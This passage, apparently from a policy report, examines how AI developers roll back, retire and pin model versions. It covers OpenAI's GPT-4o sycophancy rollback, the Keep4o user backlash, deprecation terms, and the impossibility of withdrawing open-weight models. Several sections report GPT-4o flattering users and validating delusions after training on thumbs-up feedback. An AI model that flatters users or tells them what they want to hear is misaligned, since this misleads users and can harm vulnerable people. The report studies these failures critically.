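The model also assumes that a correction removes all the harm, which retraining often fails to do. Suppose it removes only half, and consider liability alone. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the remaining harm, so correcting the fault saves it only half of its liability and it acts only if a exceeds 0.60. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken reasonable care pays nothing, so the threshold would stay at 0.30 if a court accepted the partial correction as reasonable. Shavell found this advantage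 in the negligence rule, under which even a firm with limited assets may take proper care because doing so frees it from all liability.

### How to tell whether a is high or low

Outsiders could in principle estimate a by dividing what a fault cost the developer by the harm it did. They can sometimes see the developer's cost. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers, so the company itself bore at least part of that cost. But outsiders cannot calculate a from the settlement without an agreed estimate of the harm to copyright holders.

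Comparing response times may be more practical. If a developer corrects faults that harm strangers as quickly as equally serious faults that harm its largest customers, the value of a is probably not much lower for strangers. Other signs of a high value would be customers who leave when a fault becomes public and return after its repair, contracts that make the developer pay for failures, and insurers that charge less after a repair. Internal records showing that staff reported a harmful fault months before anyone acted would suggest a low value, especially if the developer corrected it only after press coverage or a court order. A pattern of claims failing because victims could not obtain the developer's records would also suggest a low value.

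A quick correction proves little if the developer gained nothing from the fault. With B at zero and the other invented numbers unchanged, the firm would act even if a were only slightly above 0.05. The most informative cases are those in which the developer had to decide whether to make a correction that would lose it users or revenue.

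## Rollbacks and reversals made under commercial and user pressure

OpenAI has withdrawn or restored versions of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, several times. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that test users had liked and come back to more often. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within a week. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. User pressure did not always push OpenAI towards a safer model, and the users who complained loudest were not necessarily the ones the model had harmed.

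### How the April 2025 update passed its tests

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces the problem partly to how OpenAI measured success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

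For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI also had people try each version by hand. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the version called HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

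The accounts conflict on whether anyone identified the fault before release. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy had not been explicitly flagged in hands-on testing, and that some testers had worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had noticed the fault before any ordinary customer complained, and the failure was its decision to release anyway. Both accounts agree that OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against good results from users and went ahead because of those results. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

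### The rollback and the version that came back

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. Users began mocking it at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery until the rollback took effect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the rollback on 29 April.

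OpenAI traced much of the fault to user feedback. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI added that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this because they also measured what users liked.

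Both of OpenAI's accounts say that users were returned to an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour, but neither identifies that version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March. The release notes are consistent with this, listing an update to GPT-4o on 27 March and none between then and 25 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also says that the March version came back, and that it had sycophancy problems of its own.

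The sources therefore agree on which version OpenAI went back to, but not on how good it was. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would cover GG as well as HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because using an older version would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, but a reader of OpenAI's explanations could easily have concluded that the flattery was gone.

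### The fault that took months

GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people a day and stayed in place until 7 August, 100 days after the rollback. OpenAI's release notes list no other change to GPT-4o's personality in that time.

OpenAI had received a warning before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders got a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

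Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and some families have sued. The cases suggest that ChatGPT's flattery could be dangerous as well as annoying, but they do not establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused or which version each person was using.

Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also cast doubt on daily use as a measure of success. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not establish that heavy use caused the harm, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. But it means OpenAI could not treat rising use as evidence that the product was doing people good.

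GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and challenged delusions. An update in October improved its handling of distress. OpenAI withdrew HH in four days, but took about five months after the March emails to introduce a default model that dealt with the broader fault.

Part of the difference is technical, since OpenAI had an older version ready in April but had to train a new one for August. Users were also more likely to complain about HH, because anyone could see that its praise for a bad café was absurd, whereas a user who believes that a chatbot has revealed a hidden truth has no reason to complain about it.

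### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT as soon as it launched GPT-5, which surprised Willison (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). This time, users complained about losing the model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users whose working routines had broken and others who had lost something like a companion. In a Reddit post that 10,000 people upvoted, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

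Altman promised on Sunday 10 August to bring the model back, and admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. Two days later the model was available to all paying customers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Free users did not get it back. On 15 August OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and said it had found no increase in sycophancy in its own tests. In September OpenAI postponed the retirement of an older voice mode because some users were attached to it.

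In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, one message at a time, even if the user had chosen the restored GPT-4o. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This kept GPT-4o available for most purposes and gave vulnerable users some protection, but customers could not count on getting the model they had selected.

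### "Code Orange" and the 5% goal

By mid-October, Altman was saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could choose its personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations with it.

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

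The memo is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI saw a commercial cost in its own correction (B in the incentive formula), but weaker evidence of what the company then did. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks returning users because people come back to a useful product. Later updates made the models more conversational, but in March 2026 the company also cut back "teaser-style" phrases that might have kept people reading, such as "You'll never believe…".

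### Retirement at 0.1% of users

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to software developers. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities GPT-4o's admirers had asked for. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

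The 0.1% figure depends on who is counted. If ChatGPT had 400 million daily users and 5% of them paid, 0.1% would be 400,000 people. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so those 400,000 would be 2% of the people who had the choice. OpenAI had also made different models the default and was sending some GPT-4o conversations to other models. Low use was a reasonable ground for retiring the model, but it did not measure how much the remaining users would lose.

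### What two studies of the Keep4o movement found

Users who wanted GPT-4o back posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first wave of these posts, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers hand-coded the full sample of 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks, and about 6% did both.

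Lai then used word lists to test whether losing the choice of model had turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Among posts with strongly coercive words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice only indirectly or not at all. Grief and attachment showed no such pattern. The difference in rights language is suggestive, but only 31 posts were in the strongly coercive group, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced".

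*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the whole dispute from August 2025 to March 2026, using 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The table gives the most common reasons and demands, and a post could count under two reasons.

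| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason | Demand | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% | Explanation and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Style and quality of answers | 31% | Restored or continued access | 42% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | An end to changes in the model's behaviour | 21% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | More control over the choice of model | 20% |

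Only about 1% of the posts that made a demand asked for compensation or similar redress. Slightly more posts demanded accountability than access, which suggests that many posters objected to how OpenAI made its decisions as well as to the loss of the model.

These percentages are uncertain. Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons, on 200 posts, but not the coding of demands. For the six main reasons, agreement between one human coder and the majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average account posted about ten times, so a few very active people could have a large effect on the totals. Both studies cover only people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag, so they are good evidence of what campaigners wanted but not of how many other users agreed.

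### The cases for keeping and removing GPT-4o

Users had reasons to object to losing GPT-4o whether or not they believed it was a person. Some had spent months learning how to get good work out of it, and a model with higher test scores could still be worse for their purposes. One creative professional in Lai's sample described the loss as that of a business partner, without notice. Paying customers had bought a service that let them choose a model and then lost that choice. Wu adds that large organisations can protect themselves through contracts and technical staff, while individuals usually cannot, and that users know things about a model's effects that a developer's tests miss.

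Suddenly removing GPT-4o could itself harm people who relied on it emotionally. Platformer recommended that developers give at least several months' notice before withdrawing any model, except where there was a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI gave no notice in August and about two weeks' notice in January, although by January users had known for months that it wanted to replace the model.

The safety case is that the warmth people valued was closely tied to the validation that harmed some of them. A user's liking for a model is poor evidence that it is safe, especially if that user is losing touch with reality. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible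 signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. Even a small improvement in how a model treats such users could therefore help many of them.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested both sides' claims. They ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times with each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI system scored each of the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

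| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the other two differences were not. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But the newer model was more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional.

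The study's scoring system belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded, and no human experts checked its scores. The study measured six qualities, but not flattery, the fault at the centre of the dispute. Users may have been right that GPT-4o felt different even if it was no more empathetic by this measure. Keeman and Keeman suggest that its answers varied more, so people remembered the best ones.

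On this evidence, the safety case for changing the default model is strong. The case for taking GPT-4o away from every adult who had chosen it is weaker, particularly once OpenAI could send sensitive conversations to another model. The users' arguments strongly support giving notice and an explanation, but give less support to keeping the model forever. OpenAI attributed the final retirement to low use and its wish to concentrate on the models most people used, rather than to safety.

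### Replika and an earlier argument inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had argued about emotional dependence five years earlier. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using one of OpenAI's language models, and many of its users had fallen in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

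Replika continued without OpenAI, and in 2023 the company itself removed erotic role-play. According to research that Lai summarises, users experienced the change as the death of a companion. They felt grief and betrayal, as some GPT-4o users did two years later. A company that encourages attachment makes its product harder to correct, because even a change meant to reduce harm will hurt some of the people it is supposed to protect.

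### The end of automatic routing for free users

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models behind a router, software that sent harder questions to a slower reasoning model (Fortune, 2025). Some users suspected that the router was sending them to cheaper models. OpenAI responded within five days by letting users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

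On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing questions from free users and those on its cheap Go plan to the reasoning model. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI said in its release notes that it made the change to maximise choice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted it as a way to save money, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* emphasised that people expect quick answers.

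OpenAI's explanation is not very convincing, since it could have offered the manual choice and kept the automatic one. The other two explanations are compatible, because the instant model was both cheaper and faster. Users who did not know about the reasoning option would probably get worse answers to hard questions. The announcement covered only routing for reasoning, not the separate routing of sensitive conversations.

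### Who noticed, who decided and how long it took

OpenAI made the final decision in almost all of these cases, even when users had pressured it into making one. The table also includes a little-known rollback of the o4-mini model in June 2025.

| Case | Who noticed | Who decided | What moved them | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH update withdrawn | Staff before release, then users | OpenAI | Public ridicule and internal signals | 4 days from full release |
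| Wider flattery reduced with GPT-5 | Users who emailed Altman | OpenAI | Research and reports of harm | About 5 months |
| GPT-4o restored | Users who had lost it | OpenAI | Complaints, especially from paying customers | 5 days |
| GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT | OpenAI, from usage figures | OpenAI | Low use and newer models, by its account | 6 months after restoration |
| Automatic routing ended for free users | Not public | OpenAI | Choice, by its account; cost or speed, by others' | 18 weeks from launch |
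| Replika stopped using OpenAI's model | OpenAI's researchers | The two companies | Worries about dependence and sexual content | About a year |
| o4-mini update withdrawn | Automated monitoring | OpenAI | More answers flagged for their content | Less than a week |

The two fastest responses to users came when many of them could see the problem immediately and complain in public. One response removed a fault, and the other brought back a model that was probably less safe. User pressure can evidently make a developer act within days, but it gives little reason to look after people who do not complain.

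### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Cases usually become public because the fault was obvious, many people used the product, or a journalist persuaded employees to talk. ChatGPT met all three conditions, but a model that a lender uses to reject applicants might meet none, so a fault in it could last for years without appearing in a table like the one above.

Suppose that developers' models have 100 serious faults, of which 20 are easy for users to see. Developers correct 18 of those within a month, but only eight of the 80 hidden ones. Anyone who studied only the visible faults would conclude that developers correct 90% of serious faults within a month, when the true figure is 26%.

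The bias can also make developers look worse than they are, because they may correct many faults before anyone outside notices. OpenAI's release notes cover the o4-mini rollback in a single sentence. In another entry, the company disclosed that on 10 January 2026 it had accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, which is meant for harder questions. It restored the setting on 4 February. Both quick repairs and long-lasting mistakes can go almost unnoticed, and outsiders learn of them only if the developer discloses them or someone inside the company talks.

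## Retirement schedules, pinned versions and who controls each deployed copy

When a developer rolls back or replaces a model, it changes the version that people get by default. Many business customers instead choose a fixed version, which they use through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to the model. That version stays available until the developer shuts it down. Others buy the same model from a cloud company with its own timetable. A correction can therefore reach ChatGPT's users in a day but take half a year longer to reach a lender's software.

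### From release to shutdown

Developers sell models under two kinds of name. A snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to one fixed version and often includes a date. An alias refers to whichever version the developer currently prefers. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Software that requests a snapshot is pinned to that version, while software that requests an alias gets each new version automatically. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a release, and advised customers to use them for experiments but to pin a version in finished products.

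A model name without a date can refer to a pinned version rather than an alias. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, but it promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind each dateless name stays the same.

Before shutting down a version, the developer deprecates it, which means announcing a later shutdown date. Until then the version keeps working, and customers have time to test a replacement. After the shutdown, requests either fail or go to a different model.

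The recommended replacement may change during the notice period. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5. That summer, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer that started early would have tested a model that OpenAI later stopped recommending. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, tries to avoid this by naming a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement.

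### What the sellers promise

The table compares the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic (in *Model deprecations*) and Microsoft set out in 2026 with the notices in Google's Gemini API changelog.

| Seller | Notice before shutdown | Who sets the date | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | OpenAI | They fail, unless OpenAI agrees to sell the customer dedicated capacity |
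| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Anthropic, except on services that Amazon or Google operates | They fail |
| Google | From the same day to 103 days in 2026 | Google | They fail or go to a newer model |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days, or 30 for previews | Microsoft, normally 18 months after launch | They go to a newer model or fail, depending on the type of service and the customer's settings |

OpenAI allows itself a shorter period when safety or compliance concerns require one, and Microsoft reserves the right to make emergency retirements for security or compliance problems. Anthropic lists no exception to its 60 days, but a government order can override that promise, as the 90-minute takedown order did in 2026. The exceptions let a seller act quickly but don't require it to, and the people a model affects cannot invoke them.

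Sellers can rewrite these terms too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety required an early retirement. By November it had removed that promise and added image models to the group that gets three months' notice. It had given older image models six months' notice in June, but gave GPT Image 2 only three months in November.

Anthropic, which retires models to free capacity for new ones, has also shortened its notice periods. Customers using Claude Opus 3 had 189 days' notice in 2025, but every retirement Anthropic announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually about a year after release, so customers have some warning before the formal notice.

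Google has moved fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's log contains no earlier warning. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, records that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro were also to start going to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December. On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google.

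Automatic rerouting gets a correction to every customer on the same day, and their software usually keeps running. But a customer that misses the announcement may not realise that it tested a different model from the one it now uses. Returning an error instead is more disruptive, but customers are much less likely to miss the change.

Microsoft lets customers on its standard service choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only when the old version retires, or never upgrade, in which case their software stops working at retirement. This can delay a correction, because each customer can take months to accept the replacement after the developer has decided to replace a faulty version.

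### GPT-4o's many end dates

When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said it was making no changes to the API "at this time". The model's end date now depends on whether a customer uses it through ChatGPT or the API.

| Copy of GPT-4o | End date | Who set the date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for individual users | 13 February 2026 | OpenAI |
| The API alias chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | OpenAI |
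| Two older snapshots on Microsoft's standard service | 31 March 2026 | Microsoft |
| Custom chatbots of business and education customers in ChatGPT | 3 April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Newest snapshot on Microsoft's service | 1 October 2026, as planned in June | Microsoft |
| Oldest snapshot in OpenAI's API | 23 October 2026 | OpenAI |
| Other two snapshots in OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 | OpenAI |
| Newest snapshot at Core42, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi | 14 April 2027 | Core42 |
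| Versions that customers have fine-tuned on Microsoft's service | 1 October 2027 | Microsoft |

GPT-4o is still available through OpenAI's API in December 2026, but OpenAI will shut it down in mid-January. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October, 92 days ahead. In its terms, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and GPT-4o does not resemble any of the specialised variants it lists as exceptions. OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason in the notice, and a customer complained on its developer forum about a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI may have a reason it has not published, but it appears to have broken its own rule, so customers have reason to treat the six months as a policy that OpenAI can depart from.

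Business customers could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT for longer than individuals could, though it is unclear how much longer. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 3 April as the final date on every plan. But in June, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* described GPT-4o as retired and still listed it among the older models that an organisation's administrator could switch on.

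The copies on cloud services may last longest. Core42 plans to keep GPT-4o for three months after OpenAI's own API drops it, although its dates depend on what its suppliers offer. Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* lists no replacement. Microsoft's fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, should last even longer, whereas OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. In February 2026, Microsoft planned to end its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2027, but by June it had moved the date to 1 October. Microsoft evidently can extend a model's life, but it doesn't let individual customers make that decision and tells them that it does not grant extensions.

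Other hosts have different rules. Microsoft's separate service for the US government was due to keep GPT-4.1 until October 2027, a year longer than its commercial service. DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model, though it may follow the developer's schedule for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's lifecycle policy does not settle whether OpenAI could require Microsoft to retire a model in an emergency, which would depend on the contract between the two companies. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take care when a partner also holds the weights, and that advice applies directly to this arrangement.

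One version of GPT-4o is no longer available anywhere. In March 2025, OpenAI offered the model then running in ChatGPT to API customers as chatgpt-4o-latest, and planned to release a dated snapshot later. Wu found that this snapshot never appeared, so the newest one is from November 2024. The version that ChatGPT's users had for much of 2025, before and after the April update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, was therefore available only under names that OpenAI could reassign to other models. Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o cannot get that version back through the API, and researchers cannot test whether it handled vulnerable users worse than the versions before and after it.

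### How long a fault stays in use

An invented example makes it possible to compare the delays. A developer finds a fault on day 0 that affects every version in use. It moves 60% of traffic to a corrected version on day 1. Another 25% comes from customers who have pinned the old version and stay on it until day 90, and the last 15% goes to a cloud host that keeps the old version until day 180. If s is each group's share of traffic and t the number of days before it moves, the total exposure is

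exposure = sum of (s × t) = (0.60 × 1) + (0.25 × 90) + (0.15 × 180) = 50.1

Exposure is measured in full-traffic days, each equal to one day with all traffic going to the faulty version. If everyone had moved on day 1, the exposure would have been 1 full-traffic day.

| What changes | Exposure in full-traffic days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1 |
| Default traffic moves within an hour | 49.5 |
| Pinned customers move on day 7 | 29.4 |
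| The cloud host moves on day 7 | 24.2 |
| Pinned customers and the host both move on day 7 | 3.4 |

The developer moves most of its traffic quickly, but the 40% that moves late accounts for about 99% of the exposure, and the cloud host alone accounts for more than half. Updating the default version faster would barely reduce the total, whereas a contract that let the developer move the other two groups within a week would cut it by more than 90%.

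The calculation counts every request equally, although some lead to far more harm than others. A pinned model that rejects loan applicants might hurt more people than a chatbot with ten times the traffic, or fewer if the lender's staff check its decisions.

Exposure also depends on which version introduced the fault. Suppose instead that the developer introduces a fault in a new default version and takes four days to roll it back. If the pinned customers and the cloud host are still on an older version without the fault, exposure is 0.60 × 4, or 2.4. If everyone had upgraded automatically, it would have been 4.

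### The case for pinning and its cost

A business that has tested a model knows how that version behaves, and a replacement with better average scores can still do worse at the business's particular task. A hospital that has checked a model's summaries of patient records would need to check the new version's summaries after an upgrade. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Customers can do that only if the old version stays available long enough and nobody replaces it without warning.

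Some customers also depend on qualities that test scores don't measure. On OpenAI's forum, one developer feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game, and another asked the company to keep two old speech models because people knew their voices.

Researchers need fixed versions to repeat an experiment or compare an old model with a new one. Anthropic acknowledges that they lose this ability when a model is retired. Pinned versions also help outsiders monitor the developer, since a change in the default is easier to detect when the earlier version is still available.

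But pinning also lets a customer postpone a correction for reasons unrelated to testing. The hypothetical lender from earlier, for example, might find its faulty rule profitable. If it has pinned that version, it can choose to keep the rule until the shutdown date, even though the developer has corrected the default and both the developer and the applicants want the fault gone.

The case for pinning is strong when an update offers only general improvements, and much weaker when the old version is seriously harming people who never chose it. The safety exceptions in OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms roughly follow this distinction, though the seller decides whether a fault is serious enough to qualify. A developer that operates the pinned copy itself can also add a filter without changing the weights. The filter would reduce the harm while the customer tests a replacement, but it would also change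 the behaviour the customer had tried to keep fixed.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Pinning the weights does not hold constant everything that affects a model's answers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, without changing the models' names, it corrected a fault in how its software prepared images for them. The fault had made both models worse at understanding pictures. OpenAI's *Changelog* advised customers who use images to repeat their tests. The change was an improvement, but a customer that had finished testing on 24 September had results for a system no longer in use.

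Aliases change much more often. OpenAI introduced one called chat-latest in May 2026 and pointed it at a newer ChatGPT model in June, August and October. It announced each change, but the announcements do not describe how the answers would differ, so customers could tell that they needed to test again but not what to look for.

Some changes come to light only later. OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning, for example, came to light in early 2026. Developers on OpenAI's forum have also discussed an apparent decline in non-English voice assistants, comparing the model served under the name gpt-realtime-mini with its October 2025 snapshot. Such complaints can reveal a real fault, but without a controlled test they do not establish what changed.

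Outsiders can measure these changes by asking a model the same questions at intervals, as The New York Times did with Grok's political answers. Detecting small changes takes many questions. If a model gets 90% of answers right one month and 86% the next, with a different set of 100 questions each time, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, so the four-point drop could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions each time, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the same drop is unlikely to be chance.

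A tester should also ask a pinned version the same questions on the same days. If only the alias's answers get worse, the new model is probably the cause. If both versions' answers get worse, the cause may be the surrounding software or a fault in the test. Testers can no longer make this comparison once the developer shuts down the pinned version.

### What preserving the weights allows

A developer can shut a model down without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term. Its reasons include the loss to users and researchers, safety risks, and the possibility that a model's own welfare matters. The company also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcripts with its analysis of how the model was used. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial were mostly neutral about retirement but included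 a request for more help for users attached to a particular model. The company then published a trial version of a support page for such users.

Because Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models, it can return one to service if its replacement turns out to be worse. It can also investigate a harm discovered years later by running the version people were using at the time. A court might also want that version as evidence in a lawsuit, but a developer that had destroyed its only copy could not provide it.

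The commitment does not let anyone outside Anthropic run, inspect or download a retired model. Researchers who want to repeat an old experiment still need the company's permission and computing power. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point" but has set no date. Outsiders have no evident way to check that the weights still exist.

Preservation also makes withdrawal easier to reverse, since Anthropic could bring back a model it had retired because of a fault. It also conflicts with another of the company's 2025 plans, to delete weights it could not protect from theft. If thieves came close to stealing a retired model, Anthropic would have to choose between keeping its promise to preserve the weights and deleting them.

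## Why a model with published weights cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic can promise to preserve its retired models because outsiders cannot download their weights. But anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own computer, and the developer cannot change or delete those copies.

### From upload to private use

A developer usually releases a model by uploading its weights to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with a licence that sets out how people may use and copy them. Some people who download the files compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper computer, and upload the smaller version under their own names. Others train the model further and publish the result, known as a derivative. A company or hobbyist may then run a copy on private machines, perhaps inside a product whose users never learn which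 model it contains.

The last column of the table assumes that the government has the necessary legal power.

| Step | What the developer can stop | What the hosting site can stop | What a government can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before upload | The whole release | The upload to its own site | A release by a developer it can reach |
| Official copy online | New downloads from the official page | New downloads from its site | New downloads from sites it can reach |
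| Copy downloaded | Nothing directly, though it can sue over a broken licence | Nothing | Illegal use that it can detect |
| Compressed copies and derivatives | Only what it can persuade a site to remove | Any copy it recognises on its own site | Distribution by sites it can reach |
| Private hosting | Nothing directly | Nothing | Use by operators it can find and reach |

Deleting the official copy of a model stops new downloads only from that page. Revoking the licence might make continued use unlawful, but the files would still work. Many developers have also chosen licences that let anyone pass copies on, so a person who re-uploads a withdrawn model may be doing nothing wrong. To end the model's use, someone would have to find everyone who has a copy and get each of them to stop.

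### What happened when developers tried

According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 only to approved researchers who accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Others soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. CyberScoop reported that LLaMA was by then easy to download through various torrents. Meta's restrictive licence gave it good grounds for the requests, but they could work only on websites willing to comply.

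In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it within hours because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Slashdot quotes a report that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any model before publication. Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again before the researchers deleted it, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet.

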